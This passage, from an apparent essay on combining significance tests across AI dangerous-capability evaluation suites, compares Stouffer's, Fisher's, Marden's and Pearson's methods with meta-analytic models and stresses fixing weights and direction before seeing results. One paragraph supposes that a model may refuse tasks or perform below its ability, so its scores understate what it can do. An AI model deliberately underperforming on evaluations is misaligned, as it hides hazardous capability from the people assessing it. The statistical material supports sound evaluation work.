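(Σδ_i)²/(k·Σδ_i²) = 1/(1 + CV²),

where CV is the *coefficient of variation* of the δ_i, meaning their standard deviation divided by their average. This is also the Stouffer noncentrality divided by the omnibus noncentrality. The omnibus statistic contains all of the signal, Σδ_i², mixed with k degrees of freedom of noise. Stouffer's has only one degree of freedom of noise, but it contains only the fraction 1/(1 + CV²) of the signal.

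The Stouffer test therefore needs fewer items whenever that fraction is greater than the ratio of the required noncentralities. For eight suites, a one-sided test and 80% power, the condition is

1/(1 + CV²) > 6.18/15.02 = 0.41,

which means a CV below about 1.2. The effects can vary a good deal, with a standard deviation slightly larger than their average, before the omnibus test does better. The average does have to be positive, since a one-sided test cannot detect an average decline.

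If m of the eight suites have the same effect and the rest have none, the fraction is m/8. It must exceed 0.41 for the one-sided Stouffer test to have more power, so at least four suites must show the effect. A two-sided Stouffer test needs a noncentrality of 7.85, which raises the threshold to 7.85/15.02 = 0.52, so at least five suites must show the effect. When exactly four do, the Stouffer test has more power than the omnibus test only if the developer fixed the direction in advance.

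The table shows the number of items the Stouffer test needs divided by the number the omnibus test needs, for several patterns. A value below 1 means the Stouffer test needs fewer items.

| True effects on the eight suites | 1/(1 + CV²) | One-sided Stouffer | Two-sided Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all eight | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Equal on six, zero on two | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Equal on five, zero on three | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
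| Equal on four, zero on four | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Equal on three, zero on five | 0.38 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Present on one, zero on seven | 0.13 | 3.29 | 4.18 |
| Equal in size, one negative | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Equal in size, two negative | 0.25 | 1.65 | 2.09 |

Stouffer's method loses more power when a suite has a negative effect than when it has no effect, because a negative score also cancels a positive one. It still has much more power than the omnibus test when two suites show no effect, but much less when the new model is worse on those two suites by as much as it is better on the others. Its power therefore depends more on the effects having the same direction than on their having the same size.

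Multiplying the fraction by k gives (Σδ_i)²/Σδ_i², which works as an effective number of suites that share the effect. (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy use the same formula, with weights in place of effects, as an effective sample size.) For eight suites, this number must be above 3.3 for the one-degree-of-freedom test to have more power. The proportion of suites that must show the effect falls as suites are added: three of four, four of eight, six of 16 and eight of 32. It also depends somewhat on the power the developer wants. With eight suites, three are enough at 50% power, but four are still needed at 90%.

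Some of the variation in δ comes from the sizes of the suites, not from the model. In the earlier example of seven suites with 50 items and one with 800, 1/(1 + CV²) is 0.66, so equal weights lose a third of the signal even though the new model's advantage is the same on every suite. Weighting each suite by one over its standard error recovers all of it. With these weights, the test loses signal only when δ varies in ways that the item counts don't predict.

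Simulations show the same general pattern. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* compared six methods on p-values from one-sided t-tests. The six had similar power when every test had a real effect, but adding tests with no effect reduced the power of Stouffer's method quickly and that of Fisher's more slowly. A developer who expects a new model to improve on most suites therefore has good reason to use the one-degree-of-freedom test, but another test is likely to be better if the improvement may appear on only two or three.

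### The asymptotic case for Fisher's method

Developers may have reason to use Stouffer's method even though Littell and Folks proved in 1973 that, by a criterion due to R. R. Bahadur, no method of combining independent p-values is better than Fisher's, and Stouffer's is worse. *Karl Pearson's Meta-Analysis Revisited* (Owen, 2009) notes that Fisher's method is also the more widely used of the two, and that standard references treat it as a kind of default.

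Bahadur's criterion concerns how fast a p-value shrinks as the data grow. *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) defines the *exact slope* of a test as the limit of −2 ln p divided by the number of observations. A test with twice the slope of another needs half as much data to reach the same significance level, if that level is extremely strict.

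For z-scores, the slopes follow from the fact that far in the tail of a normal distribution, p is roughly e^(−z²/2), so −2 ln p is roughly z². With many items per suite, Stouffer's combined z is close to Σδ_i/√k, and its slope is proportional to (Σδ_i)²/k. Fisher's statistic adds the separate values of −2 ln p_i, so its slope is proportional to Σδ_i² if none of the effects is negative. These expressions are the same two noncentralities as before, so the ratio of Stouffer's slope to Fisher's is again 1/(1 + CV²). *Bahadur Efficiencies for Statistics of Truncated P-value Combination Methods* (Chen, 2018) covers the case in which only one of n tests has a real effect. Fisher's slope then equals the slope of that one test, and Stouffer's is 1/n as large.

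So Stouffer's method does lose part of the signal when the effects are unequal, as the theorem implies. But when the effects are equal, the two slopes are equal too, and Fisher's method has no advantage even by this criterion. The theorem also doesn't account for the power that Fisher's method loses to its extra degrees of freedom. Ignoring that loss raises the threshold in the crossover rule from 0.41 to 1, which Stouffer's method can equal but never exceed.

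The formula for Fisher's combined p-value shows how that cost disappears. If Fisher's statistic is x, then

p = e^(−x/2) · [1 + x/2 + (x/2)²/2! + … + (x/2)^(k−1)/(k − 1)!].

The bracket corrects for having combined k p-values. Its logarithm grows much more slowly than x, so it doesn't affect the slope in the limit. But for the eight invented suites, it raises the result from 0.0000004, the product of the p-values, to 0.021.

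The suites would also need far more items to approach the limit. With ten times as many items and the same pass rates, each suite would have a z-score of about 3.2. The value of −2 ln p would then be 86 for Stouffer's method and 75 for Fisher's, so Stouffer's would still give the smaller p-value. Both p-values would be below one in a quadrillion, so either method would easily detect the difference between the models.

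Groeneboom and Oosterhoff (1980), in *Bahadur efficiency and small-sample efficiency*, measured the same problem for the summed chi-square by comparing it with the best possible weighted sum, whose weights match the true effects exactly. The two tests are equally efficient by Bahadur's criterion, but in one case with five degrees of freedom, a 5% level and 90% power, the chi-square test needed 66 observations and the weighted sum needed 34. At the 5% level, the true efficiency of the chi-square test was between 0.55 and 0.68 with two degrees of freedom, and between 0.39 and 0.52 with five. They call Bahadur's figure a very unsatisfactory approximation in such cases.

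The omnibus test's disadvantage shrinks only slowly as the significance level gets stricter. For eight equal effects and 80% power, it needs 2.4 times as many items as one-sided Stouffer at the 5% level, 1.8 times at the 0.1% level and 1.5 times at the one-in-a-million level. Bahadur's criterion also does little to distinguish Fisher's method, since Cousins cites a finding that many other methods are optimal by the same criterion.

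Fisher's method is still a reasonable choice when the effects have the same sign. With eight suites and δ = 1 on each, its power with one-sided p-values is about 84%, slightly below Stouffer's 88%. With two-sided p-values, its power drops to roughly 49%, about the same as the summed chi-square. Most of the omnibus test's disadvantage in this example therefore comes from ignoring the sign of each result, and relatively little comes from summing log p-values instead of z-scores.

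This also explains a result that seems to contradict the crossover rule. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, Fisher's method beat Stouffer's even when most of the p-values came from real effects in the same direction. They gave both methods two-sided p-values, so Stouffer's method could not benefit from the agreement in direction.

### Why the direction and weights must come first

The small number of degrees of freedom is legitimate only if the analyst chooses the direction and weights without looking at the results. Suppose an analyst looks at the z-scores first and then picks whatever weights make the combined result largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice is to weight each suite by its own z-score, and the squared result is then

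(ΣZ_i·Z_i)²/ΣZ_i² = ΣZ_i².

This is exactly the omnibus statistic. Derkach and colleagues use the result to explain why genetic tests that choose their weights from the data had performed less well than their inventors hoped. Such a test searches over every possible pattern of effects, so it has k degrees of freedom however its formula is written.

An analyst who overlooks this will raise many false alarms. With eight suites and a true global null, ΣZ_i² exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom, 87% of the time. Milder tuning also produces false alarms. Suppose the analyst allows only weights of zero or more, where a zero weight drops the suite. With the most favorable such weights, the combined z-score exceeds the one-sided threshold of 1.645 in 58% of evaluations in which the models are equally able.

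The direction needs the same care, and it is not always obvious. If a new model takes more steps to finish a cyber task, it could be struggling, or it could be persistent enough to try more approaches. An analyst who chooses the direction for each result after seeing the scores, and always counts the difference as more capability, makes every z-score positive. If the models were equally capable, combining eight such z-scores would produce a "significant" Stouffer statistic about 85% of the time. Choosing one direction for the whole set after seeing the total only doubles the false-positive rate, as it does for a single suite.

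Some information can safely be used to set the weights. Derkach and colleagues allow weights that depend on how common each genetic variant is, because the null distribution treats those frequencies as fixed and only the trait values as random. In AI evaluations, the number of items in a suite can be used similarly if the developer sets it before testing either model. Results from earlier models are also safe to use if they don't include data from the tested model or its reference. For example, a developer could give more weight to suites that separated previous generations well. If that guess is wrong, the test loses power, but its false-positive rate stays at 5%.

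The plan should also specify which test to use, because an analyst who sees the scores first can nearly always find a reason to prefer the one with the smaller p-value. Running both tests at the 5% level and reporting whichever one rejects gives a false-positive rate between 5% and 10%. Testing each at 2.5% keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. For eight equal effects of δ = 1, the Stouffer test alone would still have 81% power at the 2.5% level.

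## Tests for a capability that appears in only some suites

A new model may improve on only one or two suites, or improve on some and get worse on others. Two more invented sets of results for the same eight suites illustrate these cases. In the first, the new model has z = 4 on one suite and z = 0 on the other seven. In the second, it has z = 2 on four suites and z = −2 on the other four. The table gives each method's combined p-value for these two sets and the original example. All are one-sided except those from the summed chi-square, which ignores the sign of z.

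| Method | All eight at 1 | One at 4, seven at 0 | Four at 2, four at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.0023 | 0.079 | 0.50 |
| Fisher | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Marden | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Summed chi-square | 0.43 | 0.042 | 0.0001 |
| Tippett | 0.75 | 0.00025 | 0.17 |

Stouffer's method detects neither of the new patterns at the 5% level, though a z-score of 4 on even one of eight suites is very unlikely to be due to chance. Marden's test, explained below, detects both but not the pattern in which all the suites agree.

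A single high score could mean the new model has a narrow skill, perhaps because its training covered one kind of task especially well. It could also mean the testers found better prompts or tools for that suite and didn't use them with the earlier model. Results may also be mixed because the model refused some tasks, or performed below its ability on them, so that its scores on those suites understate what it can do. In Stouffer's method, these low scores offset the gains elsewhere. Testers can't distinguish between these explanations using a combined p-value, so they have to look at the model's answers.

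Each p-value above comes from a single set of scores. The next table gives each test's power at the 5% level when the new model is slightly better on every suite, and when it is much better on one suite and no different on the rest.

| Test | δ = 1 on all eight | δ = 3 on one, 0 on seven |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 88% | 28% |
| Fisher, one-sided | 84% | 54% |
| Marden | 76% | 65% |
| Summed chi-square | 48% | 53% |
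| Tippett | 43% | 71% |

Switching from Stouffer's method to Fisher's lowers power by 4 percentage points in the first case and raises it by 26 in the second. The switch is worthwhile for a developer who expects a broad improvement but can't rule out a narrow one. The summed chi-square has about the same power as Fisher's method in the second case but much less in the first, mainly because it also tests for declines. It is the better choice only if declines also matter.

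### Marden's test and the cost of flexible weights

Marden's test replaces every negative z-score with zero, then squares and adds the rest:

Σ max(0, Z_i)².

Under the global null, each z-score has an even chance of being positive. If exactly j of the k suites have positive scores, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with j degrees of freedom. The number of positive scores follows a binomial distribution, so the p-value for an observed sum x is a weighted average of chi-square tail probabilities:

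p = Σ_j [C(k, j)/2^k] · P(χ²_j > x), for j from 1 to k.

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j suites out of k. Both new patterns have a sum of 16. The formula gives p = 0.005, whereas an ordinary chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom gives 0.042. The 5% threshold is 10.2 under the formula and 15.5 under the chi-square distribution.

Statisticians call this mixture a *chi-bar-squared* distribution. Owen instead gives a bound for the test that uses a chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which is correct for Fisher's statistic but not for this one. For a sum of 16 over eight suites, Owen's bound would give a one-sided p-value of 0.45. The mistake doesn't affect Owen's comparisons of power, described below, because they use thresholds found numerically.

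Marden's statistic is also the square of the largest combined z-score that an analyst can get by choosing non-negative weights after seeing the results. Choosing weights this way produces false alarms 58% of the time at the usual threshold of 1.645, so Marden's test uses a threshold of 3.19. Allowing negative weights as well would raise the threshold to 3.94, the square root of the omnibus test's threshold of 15.5.

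Cohen, Olson and Fogarty (2019), in *Multivariate One-Sided Testing in Matched Observational Studies as an Adversarial Game*, call the higher threshold "the practitioner's price". Their version of the test is for medical and social studies that measure several outcomes on the same people. These outcomes are correlated, which changes the weights in the mixture. In simulated studies with 300 matched pairs and three outcomes, they measured how well each test could detect an effect after allowing for hidden bias in who received the treatment.

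Fixed equal weights did best when the treatment affected all three outcomes equally, and flexible weights did best when the effects were 0.02, 0.20 and 0.50 standard deviations. With one strong effect and two weak ones, flexible weights performed about as well as a method that looks for the best single outcome, and equal weights did worse than both. Because flexible weights were never the worst of the three, Cohen and colleagues describe the performance that flexible weights sometimes give up as insurance against a bad choice of weights.

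### Pearson's test and Owen's comparison

Karl Pearson proposed a test in 1934 that, unlike Fisher's and Marden's one-sided tests, doesn't need a direction chosen in advance. The analyst applies Fisher's method twice, first with p-values for the new model being better and then with p-values for it being worse. The analyst then takes the larger statistic and doubles its p-value to correct for looking in both directions. This correction is very accurate because the two statistics are rarely large together. Owen showed that at a nominal level of 1%, the true false-positive rate is between 0.9975% and 1%.

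For both new patterns in the example, Pearson's p-value is 0.032, twice Fisher's 0.016. A developer who knows that a higher score means more of the hazardous capability has no reason to accept a doubled p-value in order to test the second direction. Pearson's test is more useful for measures whose direction is unclear, such as the number of steps a model takes on a cyber task.

Statisticians neglected Pearson's test for half a century because Birnbaum's 1954 paper appeared to prove it inadmissible. Owen found that Birnbaum had misread a description of the test and analyzed a different one. Owen came across the method while working on a study of aging in mice, which measured the activity of 8,932 genes in 16 tissues. A gene related to aging might show no change in some tissues and an opposite change in one or two, but most of its changes were likely to go in the same direction. The researchers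 couldn't predict which tissues would be the exceptions, and developers often can't predict which suites will be.

Owen compared the tests by calculating their power at the 1% level for 16 independent results. Between one and 16 of the results had real effects of equal size, and the rest had none. For each number of real effects, Owen set their size so that the summed chi-square had 80% power. The other tests were two-directional versions of Marden's, Stouffer's and Fisher's tests. The two-directional version of Fisher's test is Pearson's test.

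| Pattern of real effects | Best of the tests |
|---|---|
| A few, all in the same direction | Marden |
| A middling number, all in the same direction | Pearson |
| All or nearly all 16, in the same direction | Stouffer |

Pearson's test also came close to Stouffer's when nearly all the effects were real, but it did poorly when only two were. With four or more real effects, both Pearson's and Marden's tests beat the summed chi-square. When Owen reversed the sign of one effect, Stouffer's method lost the most power and Marden's the least. Stouffer's was still best when all 16 effects were real, but its power fell quickly as fewer were. The pattern was much the same with four, eight and 12 results. The main exception was that with four results, one of them negative, all three directional tests did worse than the summed chi-square.

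Under the crossover rule in the previous section, Stouffer's method can have more power than the omnibus summed chi-square test even when half the suites show no effect, but the rule compares only those two tests. Over much of the range where Stouffer's method has more power than the summed chi-square, Pearson's or Marden's test has more power than both. A developer who chooses Stouffer's method for its power should therefore have good reason to expect the effect in nearly every suite, not just most of them.

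### Whether opposite results should cancel

Whitlock (2005), in *Combining probability from independent tests*, argued that biologists should use a weighted version of Stouffer's method instead of Fisher's because it has more power and precision. Part of the argument is that contradictory results should cancel out. According to Owen, Whitlock gives the example of two studies, one finding that inbred animals are significantly larger than outbred ones and the other that they are significantly smaller. Whitlock thinks the two together should not lead anyone to reject the null hypothesis.

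Whitlock also objected that Fisher's method treats high and low p-values differently. Two p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.001, while two of 0.99 combine to 0.9998. If 0.99 is as strong evidence in one direction as 0.01 is in the other, the first result should be as far from 0 as the second is from 1. Owen replied that the mismatch comes from using one-sided p-values to answer a two-sided question. The two-sided p-values are all 0.02, and Fisher's method combines either pair to 0.0035. Owen also thought it made no sense for opposite effects to cancel in the mouse data, since a gene can become more active in one tissue and less active in another.

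I think whether opposite results should cancel depends on whether the tests measure the same thing. Whitlock's two studies estimated the same difference, so opposite results are a reason to doubt that it exists. The same is true of two suites that ask similar questions about one skill. But if one suite tests virology troubleshooting and another tests DNA design, a decline in design doesn't make the model worse at troubleshooting, and cancellation would hide a real gain. Developers who want to know whether a model has become more dangerous in *any* respect should use a test that ignores declines, such as Marden's, while those who want to know whether it has improved on average should let results cancel.

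### Combined tests from genetics

Geneticists developed their own compromise for testing groups of rare variants. *Optimal tests for rare variant effects in sequencing association studies* (Lee, Wu and Lin, 2012) notes that burden tests, which add up the variants' scores, assume all variants have effects of similar size in the same direction. A *variance-component test* instead treats the effects as random draws from a distribution with a mean of zero. Testing whether any variant has an effect then means testing whether that distribution's variance is zero (*The impact of a fine-scale population stratification on rare variant association test*). The best-known example, SKAT, uses a weighted sum of squared scores, so positive and negative effects both count as evidence.

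Lee and colleagues combined the two kinds of test in SKAT-O. According to *Progress in methods for rare variant association*, its statistic is a mixture of the other two, with a share ρ for the burden test and 1 − ρ for SKAT. In terms of suites with equal weights, this is

Q_ρ = (1 − ρ)ΣZ_i² + ρ(ΣZ_i)².

The identity from the previous section shows what ρ does. Splitting the sum of squares into agreement and disagreement gives

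Q_ρ = (1 − ρ + kρ)·kZ̄² + (1 − ρ)·Σ(Z_i − Z̄)².

At ρ = 0, agreement and disagreement count equally, and the statistic is the summed chi-square. At ρ = 1, only agreement counts, and the test is a two-sided Stouffer test. With eight suites and ρ = 0.5, agreement counts nine times as much as disagreement. The analyst calculates a p-value at each of several values of ρ, takes the smallest, and adjusts it for having tried several values.

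*RAREsim2*, a paper on simulating genetic data, reports that earlier research found such combined tests powerful across most scenarios. It also warns that including variants with no effect can dilute the signal. Derkach and colleagues simulated more than 10,000 genetic models and found that medium-sized studies had low power in plausible scenarios unless a high proportion of the chosen variants had real effects. They therefore advise researchers to put considerable effort into choosing the variants. For AI developers, the equivalent is to leave out suites unlikely to reveal the capability, provided they decide this before testing.

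Derkach and colleagues also list a simpler combination, which applies Fisher's method to the p-values from a burden test and a variance-component test. For independent suites, the analyst can combine the agreement and disagreement parts in this way, because they are independent under the global null. With a one-sided p-value for agreement, the three patterns in the first table give combined p-values of 0.017, 0.026 and 0.0002. All three are significant at the 5% level, and of the five methods in that table, only Fisher's also achieves this. But the disagreement part has no direction, so a new model that is much *worse* on one suite and unchanged on the rest can also produce a significant result.

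### Letting the data choose how many suites to count

Another approach is to combine only the most significant results and choose how many based on the data. Futschik, Taus and Zehetmayer (2017), in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis*, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and convert them to logarithms, as in Fisher's method. They then add them up one at a time, starting with the smallest p-value, and select the running total that would be most unusual under the global null. Picking the most unusual of several totals makes false alarms more likely, so they simulate the whole procedure under the global null to get a valid p-value. They call this an omnibus test, but their simulations use one-sided p-values, so declines don't count as evidence.

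They tested it on 10 hypotheses, of which 1 to 10 were false. When more were false, they made each effect smaller to keep the total signal (the sum of squared effects) the same. The table shows each method's lowest power across these cases, at the 5% level with 100 observations per hypothesis.

| Method | Lowest power |
|---|---|
| Adaptive test | 63% |
| Fisher | 49% |
| Bonferroni (smallest p-value) | 41% |
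| Stouffer | 24% |

Stouffer's method has its lowest power when only one hypothesis is false, with δ = 3. If all 10 are false, its power, calculated from the normal distribution, is 91%. The adaptive test was not always the best, but Futschik and colleagues found no case in which it did much worse than the best alternative. Its advantage was largest when the remaining effects were negative instead of zero. With one positive effect and nine negative ones of the same size, its power exceeded that of Fisher's method by more than 70 percentage points in some simulations. Fisher's method doesn't subtract negative effects as Stouffer's does, but each one adds two degrees of freedom and almost nothing to the statistic.

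Fang and colleagues compared a similar adaptive test with ordinary Fisher's method, using two-sided p-values at the 1% level. The adaptive test did better when fewer than about 30% of the results had real effects, and Fisher's did better when more than half did. They therefore combined the two tests into a *Fisher ensemble*, which converts each test's p-value to a score on the scale of a Cauchy distribution and averages the two scores. The tests use the same data, so their p-values are strongly correlated, but the Cauchy distribution's very heavy tails keep the false-positive rate close to its stated level. In simulations, the ensemble's power stayed close to that of the better test.

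Fang and colleagues also tried adding the smallest p-value to the ensemble as a third test. This helped when only one result had a real effect, but it greatly reduced power when many did. Each pattern added to a test slightly reduces its power to detect the others, so a developer should add only patterns that are realistic for the suites being pooled. For example, if the effects are expected to share a direction, another version of the ensemble uses one-sided p-values in both directions. It matched Pearson's test when real effects were common and beat it when they were rare.

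### Requiring an effect in several suites

All of these tests can reject the global null because of one extreme suite. This is a problem if the most likely explanation for a single extreme result is a flaw in the suite or better elicitation. Benjamini and Heller addressed this problem with *partial-conjunction tests*, which Owen describes. The analyst decides in advance that a finding will be useful only if at least r of the k suites have real effects, then tests the null hypothesis that fewer than r do.

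To test the null hypothesis that fewer than r of the k suites have real effects, the analyst removes the r − 1 smallest p-values and combines the rest. If the hypothesis is true, the remaining p-values are at least as large as the same number of p-values from suites with no effect. Setting r = 1 removes nothing and tests the global null. Setting r = k leaves only the largest p-value, so the test requires evidence from every suite.

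With r = 2, the test drops the suite with z = 4 from the first new pattern. The other seven p-values are all 0.5, and Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.78. This is the right result if the developer wants to guard against one faulty suite, but the test would also miss a real and dangerous skill that only one suite measures. For the pattern with four scores of 2 and four of −2, the same test gives 0.062, just short of significance.

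The original example supports a much stronger claim, even though none of its z-scores is significant alone. Fisher's method gives a p-value of 0.028 when testing whether the new model is better on at least two suites, 0.037 for at least three, 0.048 for at least four and 0.065 for at least five. An analyst who runs these tests in order and stops at the first failure can claim, at the 5% level, that the new model is better on at least four of the eight suites. With Stouffer's method, the analyst can claim at least six. Neither method identifies which suites these are or how much better the model is on them.

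## Differences between suites and laboratories

A partial-conjunction test can show that the new model is better on at least four of eight suites. Developers usually also want to know the average gain and whether it would appear on a suite that nobody has run yet. Both answers depend on the heterogeneity τ, which is the standard deviation of the true gains across suites.

### Fixed-effect and random-effects models

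For suite i, θ_i is the new model's true gain, y_i is the measured gain, and s_i is the standard error of y_i. The *fixed-effect model* assumes that θ_i equals the same value θ on every suite, so the measured gains differ only by chance. The *random-effects model* treats each θ_i as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. According to *Methods for multiancestry genome‐wide association study meta‐analysis*, the fixed-effect model is most effective for studies that are alike in design, trait definition, ancestry and environment.

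Both models estimate the average gain by giving more weight to more precise results. The fixed-effect weights are 1/s_i², and the random-effects weights are 1/(s_i² + τ²). In the earlier example of seven suites with 50 items per model and one with 800, the standard errors are about 10 points and 2.5 points. The large suite gets 70% of the weight under the fixed-effect model. If τ is 10 points, it gets only 21% under the random-effects model, because its 800 items measure the gain precisely on only one kind of task.

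In another invented example, each of eight suites measures the gain with a standard error of 3 points, which requires about 550 items per model at pass rates near 50%. The measured gains are −9, −5, −2, 2, 7, 11, 14 and 22 points, and their average is 5. The fixed-effect standard error of the average is 3/√8 = 1.06, so z is 4.7. Under the random-effects model with τ = 10, the standard error is √((3² + 10²)/8) = 3.69, and z falls to 1.35.

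### Estimating the spread

The analyst has to estimate τ from the same eight results. The usual first step is *Cochran's Q*,

Q = Σw_i(y_i − ȳ_w)², with w_i = 1/s_i²,

where ȳ_w is the average under the fixed-effect weights. If all the true gains are equal, Q follows roughly a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is the disagreement part of the summed chi-square, with weights added. Here Q is 84.9 on seven degrees of freedom, far more than chance would produce.

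*I²* expresses the excess as a proportion:

I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if this is negative.

I² estimates the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between suites, which is 92% in the example. It doesn't measure how large those differences are, because it also depends on the number of items. If τ, the standard deviation of the true gains across suites, were still 10 points but each model were tested on only 50 items, I² would be about 50%. As the number of items grew, it would approach 100%.

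The *DerSimonian–Laird* method converts the excess into an estimate of τ²:

τ̂² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i], or zero if this is negative.

The denominator is 7/9 when all eight standard errors are 3, so τ̂² is 77.9/0.778, or about 100, and τ̂ is 10 points.

All three quantities are unreliable when k is small. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 6 to 21 points. With 50 items per model and a true τ of 10, Q would be significant at the 5% level only 43% of the time, and the DerSimonian–Laird estimate would be exactly zero about one time in six. A non-significant Q from a few small suites is therefore poor evidence that they agree.

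Adding more suites also does not fix the error that estimated variances introduce into Q. Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl (2009), in *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis I. The One Parameter Case*, point out that the chi-square distribution is exact only for normal data with known variances, and analysts nearly always estimate the variances. Cochran saw the need for a correction in 1937. For pass rates, the measured result and its estimated standard error come from the same counts. If both models fail every item in a suite, the estimated standard error is zero and the suite's weight is infinite. Kulinskaya, Hoaglin and colleagues, in *A Q statistic with constant weights for assessing heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, trace several problems in random-effects meta-analysis to weights based on estimated variances, and study a version of Q whose weights do not depend on them.

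### Testing the average with few suites

The simplest random-effects test computes the standard error as if the estimate τ̂ were the true value of τ, then compares the test statistic with a normal distribution. This produces too many false positives. When τ is much larger than the standard errors and all suites are the same size, a one-sided test at a nominal 5% level has a false-positive rate of 7% with eight suites and 10% with four. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the Hartung-Knapp correction did considerably better.

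The *Hartung–Knapp* method estimates the standard error of the average from the observed scatter:

SE² = Σw*_i(y_i − μ̂)² / [(k − 1)Σw*_i], with w*_i = 1/(s_i² + τ̂²).

It then compares μ̂/SE with Student's t distribution on k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. When the standard errors are equal, this is an ordinary t-test on the eight gains. In the example, the statistic stays at 1.35, but the one-sided p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

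| Method | Standard error of the average | Test statistic | One-sided p | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.000001 | 3 to 7 points |
| Random-effects, bell curve | 3.7 | 1.35 | 0.09 | −2 to 12 points |
| Random-effects, Hartung–Knapp | 3.7 | 1.35 | 0.11 | −4 to 14 points |

The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends Hartung–Knapp as the primary method because DerSimonian–Laird tends to underestimate τ² with fewer than about 10 studies. But when the estimate of τ² is zero, the Hartung–Knapp correction sometimes gives narrower intervals than the uncorrected method. Partly for this reason, a European Food Safety Authority review, *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet*, used the correction but also ran sensitivity analyses.

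In the extreme case of the earlier eight suites with identical 10-point gains, the observed scatter is zero, so the Hartung–Knapp standard error is zero and the confidence interval has no width. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version that prevents this by keeping the standard error at or above the uncorrected one. For these suites, it gives an interval of about 2 to 18 points.

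None of these intervals describes what will happen on the next suite. For that the analyst needs a *prediction interval*, which adds the spread between suites to the uncertainty about the average:

μ̂ ± t·√(τ̂² + SE²).

With a t distribution on seven degrees of freedom, the prediction interval runs from about −20 to +30 points. (Some software uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval slightly wider.) Adding suites keeps narrowing the confidence interval, but the prediction interval never becomes much narrower than four times τ. In a meta-analysis of 48 studies presented by the statistician Wolfgang Viechtbauer (2026), the random-effects average was 0.22, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.31. The prediction interval ran from −0.22 to 0.66, so a new study could easily have a negative true effect even though the average was clearly positive.

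Extra items help very little here. To have 80% power to detect a 5-point average gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs

k = 6.18 × (τ² + s²)/5²

suites, where 6.18 is the noncentrality from the earlier power calculation. With τ = 10 and s = 3, this is about 27. With unlimited items, so that s is zero, it is still about 25. (The t distribution adds roughly two suites in each case.) A developer who stays with eight suites has at most 41% power, however many items each one contains. Reducing τ is more effective, since halving it cuts the number of suites by about three-quarters, but the result then applies to a narrower range of tasks.

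### What Stouffer's test can still establish

Stouffer's method gives the same z of 4.7 as the fixed-effect model in this example, because the standard errors are equal. Using it to test the mean null often produces false alarms. Suppose μ is zero but τ is 10. The eight z-scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 100/9) = 3.5 instead of 1, and so does Stouffer's combined z, which exceeds 1.645 about 32% of the time. Larger suites raise this rate because their standard errors are smaller. With standard errors of 1 point, it is over 40%.

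Stouffer's method is still a valid test of the global null, under which every θ_i is zero and so is τ. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of 1, and the test rejects at the nominal 5% rate. Heterogeneity therefore does not violate its assumptions.

With equal standard errors, Stouffer's method is a valid test of whether the average true gain on the eight suites tested is above zero, however much the gains vary between suites. When τ is 10 and μ is zero, that average is rarely zero and typically lies 3 or 4 points above or below it, so the 32% of rejections are not mistakes about these eight suites. The error is using the result to predict performance on other suites.

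In the example, a developer can be confident that the new model is better on average across these eight suites, but the evidence that it would be better on average across a wider population of suites is weak. Which conclusion matters depends on why the developer chose the suites. If the eight cover the specific steps of concern, there may be no wider population of interest. If they represent hundreds of possible tasks, the random-effects result is the relevant one.

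### The Han–Eskin test

Geneticists ran into a similar mismatch. They mostly want to know whether a variant affects a disease in any population, and the traditional random-effects test suits this question poorly because it allows for heterogeneity even under the null hypothesis. *Identifying small-effect genetic associations overlooked by the conventional fixed-effect model* says that the test's conservatism is one reason geneticists mostly used fixed-effect methods to search for small effects, even when effects varied between studies.

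Buhm Han and Eleazar Eskin proposed a random-effects test with a different null hypothesis, that μ and τ² are *both* zero. The alternative is that at least one of them is not. *ForestPMPlot*, a paper on software for displaying such results, gives the statistic as

S = Σ ln[s_i²/(s_i² + τ̂²)] + Σ y_i²/s_i² − Σ (y_i − μ̂)²/(s_i² + τ̂²),

where μ̂ and τ̂² are the values that make the observed results most likely. In large samples, S follows an equal mixture of chi-square distributions with one and two degrees of freedom under the null. The second degree of freedom counts only half the time because τ² cannot be negative, so its estimate is often zero. With few studies, the p-value needs a small-sample correction.

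*Genome-wide association analysis using multiple Atlantic salmon populations* shows that the statistic splits into a fixed-effect part and a heterogeneity part. In the example with gains from −9 to 22 points, the fixed-effect part is 4.7² ≈ 22.2 and the heterogeneity part is 58.0. Their total of 80.2 gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, whereas the test of the mean null gave 0.11 on the same data.

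The three patterns from the previous section show where the test is useful. The p-values are large-sample, and the Stouffer column is two-sided to match.

| z-scores on the eight suites | Stouffer | Han–Eskin | Summed chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight at 1 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| One at 4, seven at 0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.042 |
| Four at 2, four at −2 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The Han–Eskin test loses little power when the suites give similar results, and it detects widespread disagreement that Stouffer's method misses. It performs poorly when only one suite has an extreme result, because a bell curve poorly describes values such as seven zeros and a 4. It also ignores direction, so a new model that is worse on every suite gets the same p-value as one that is better by the same amounts.

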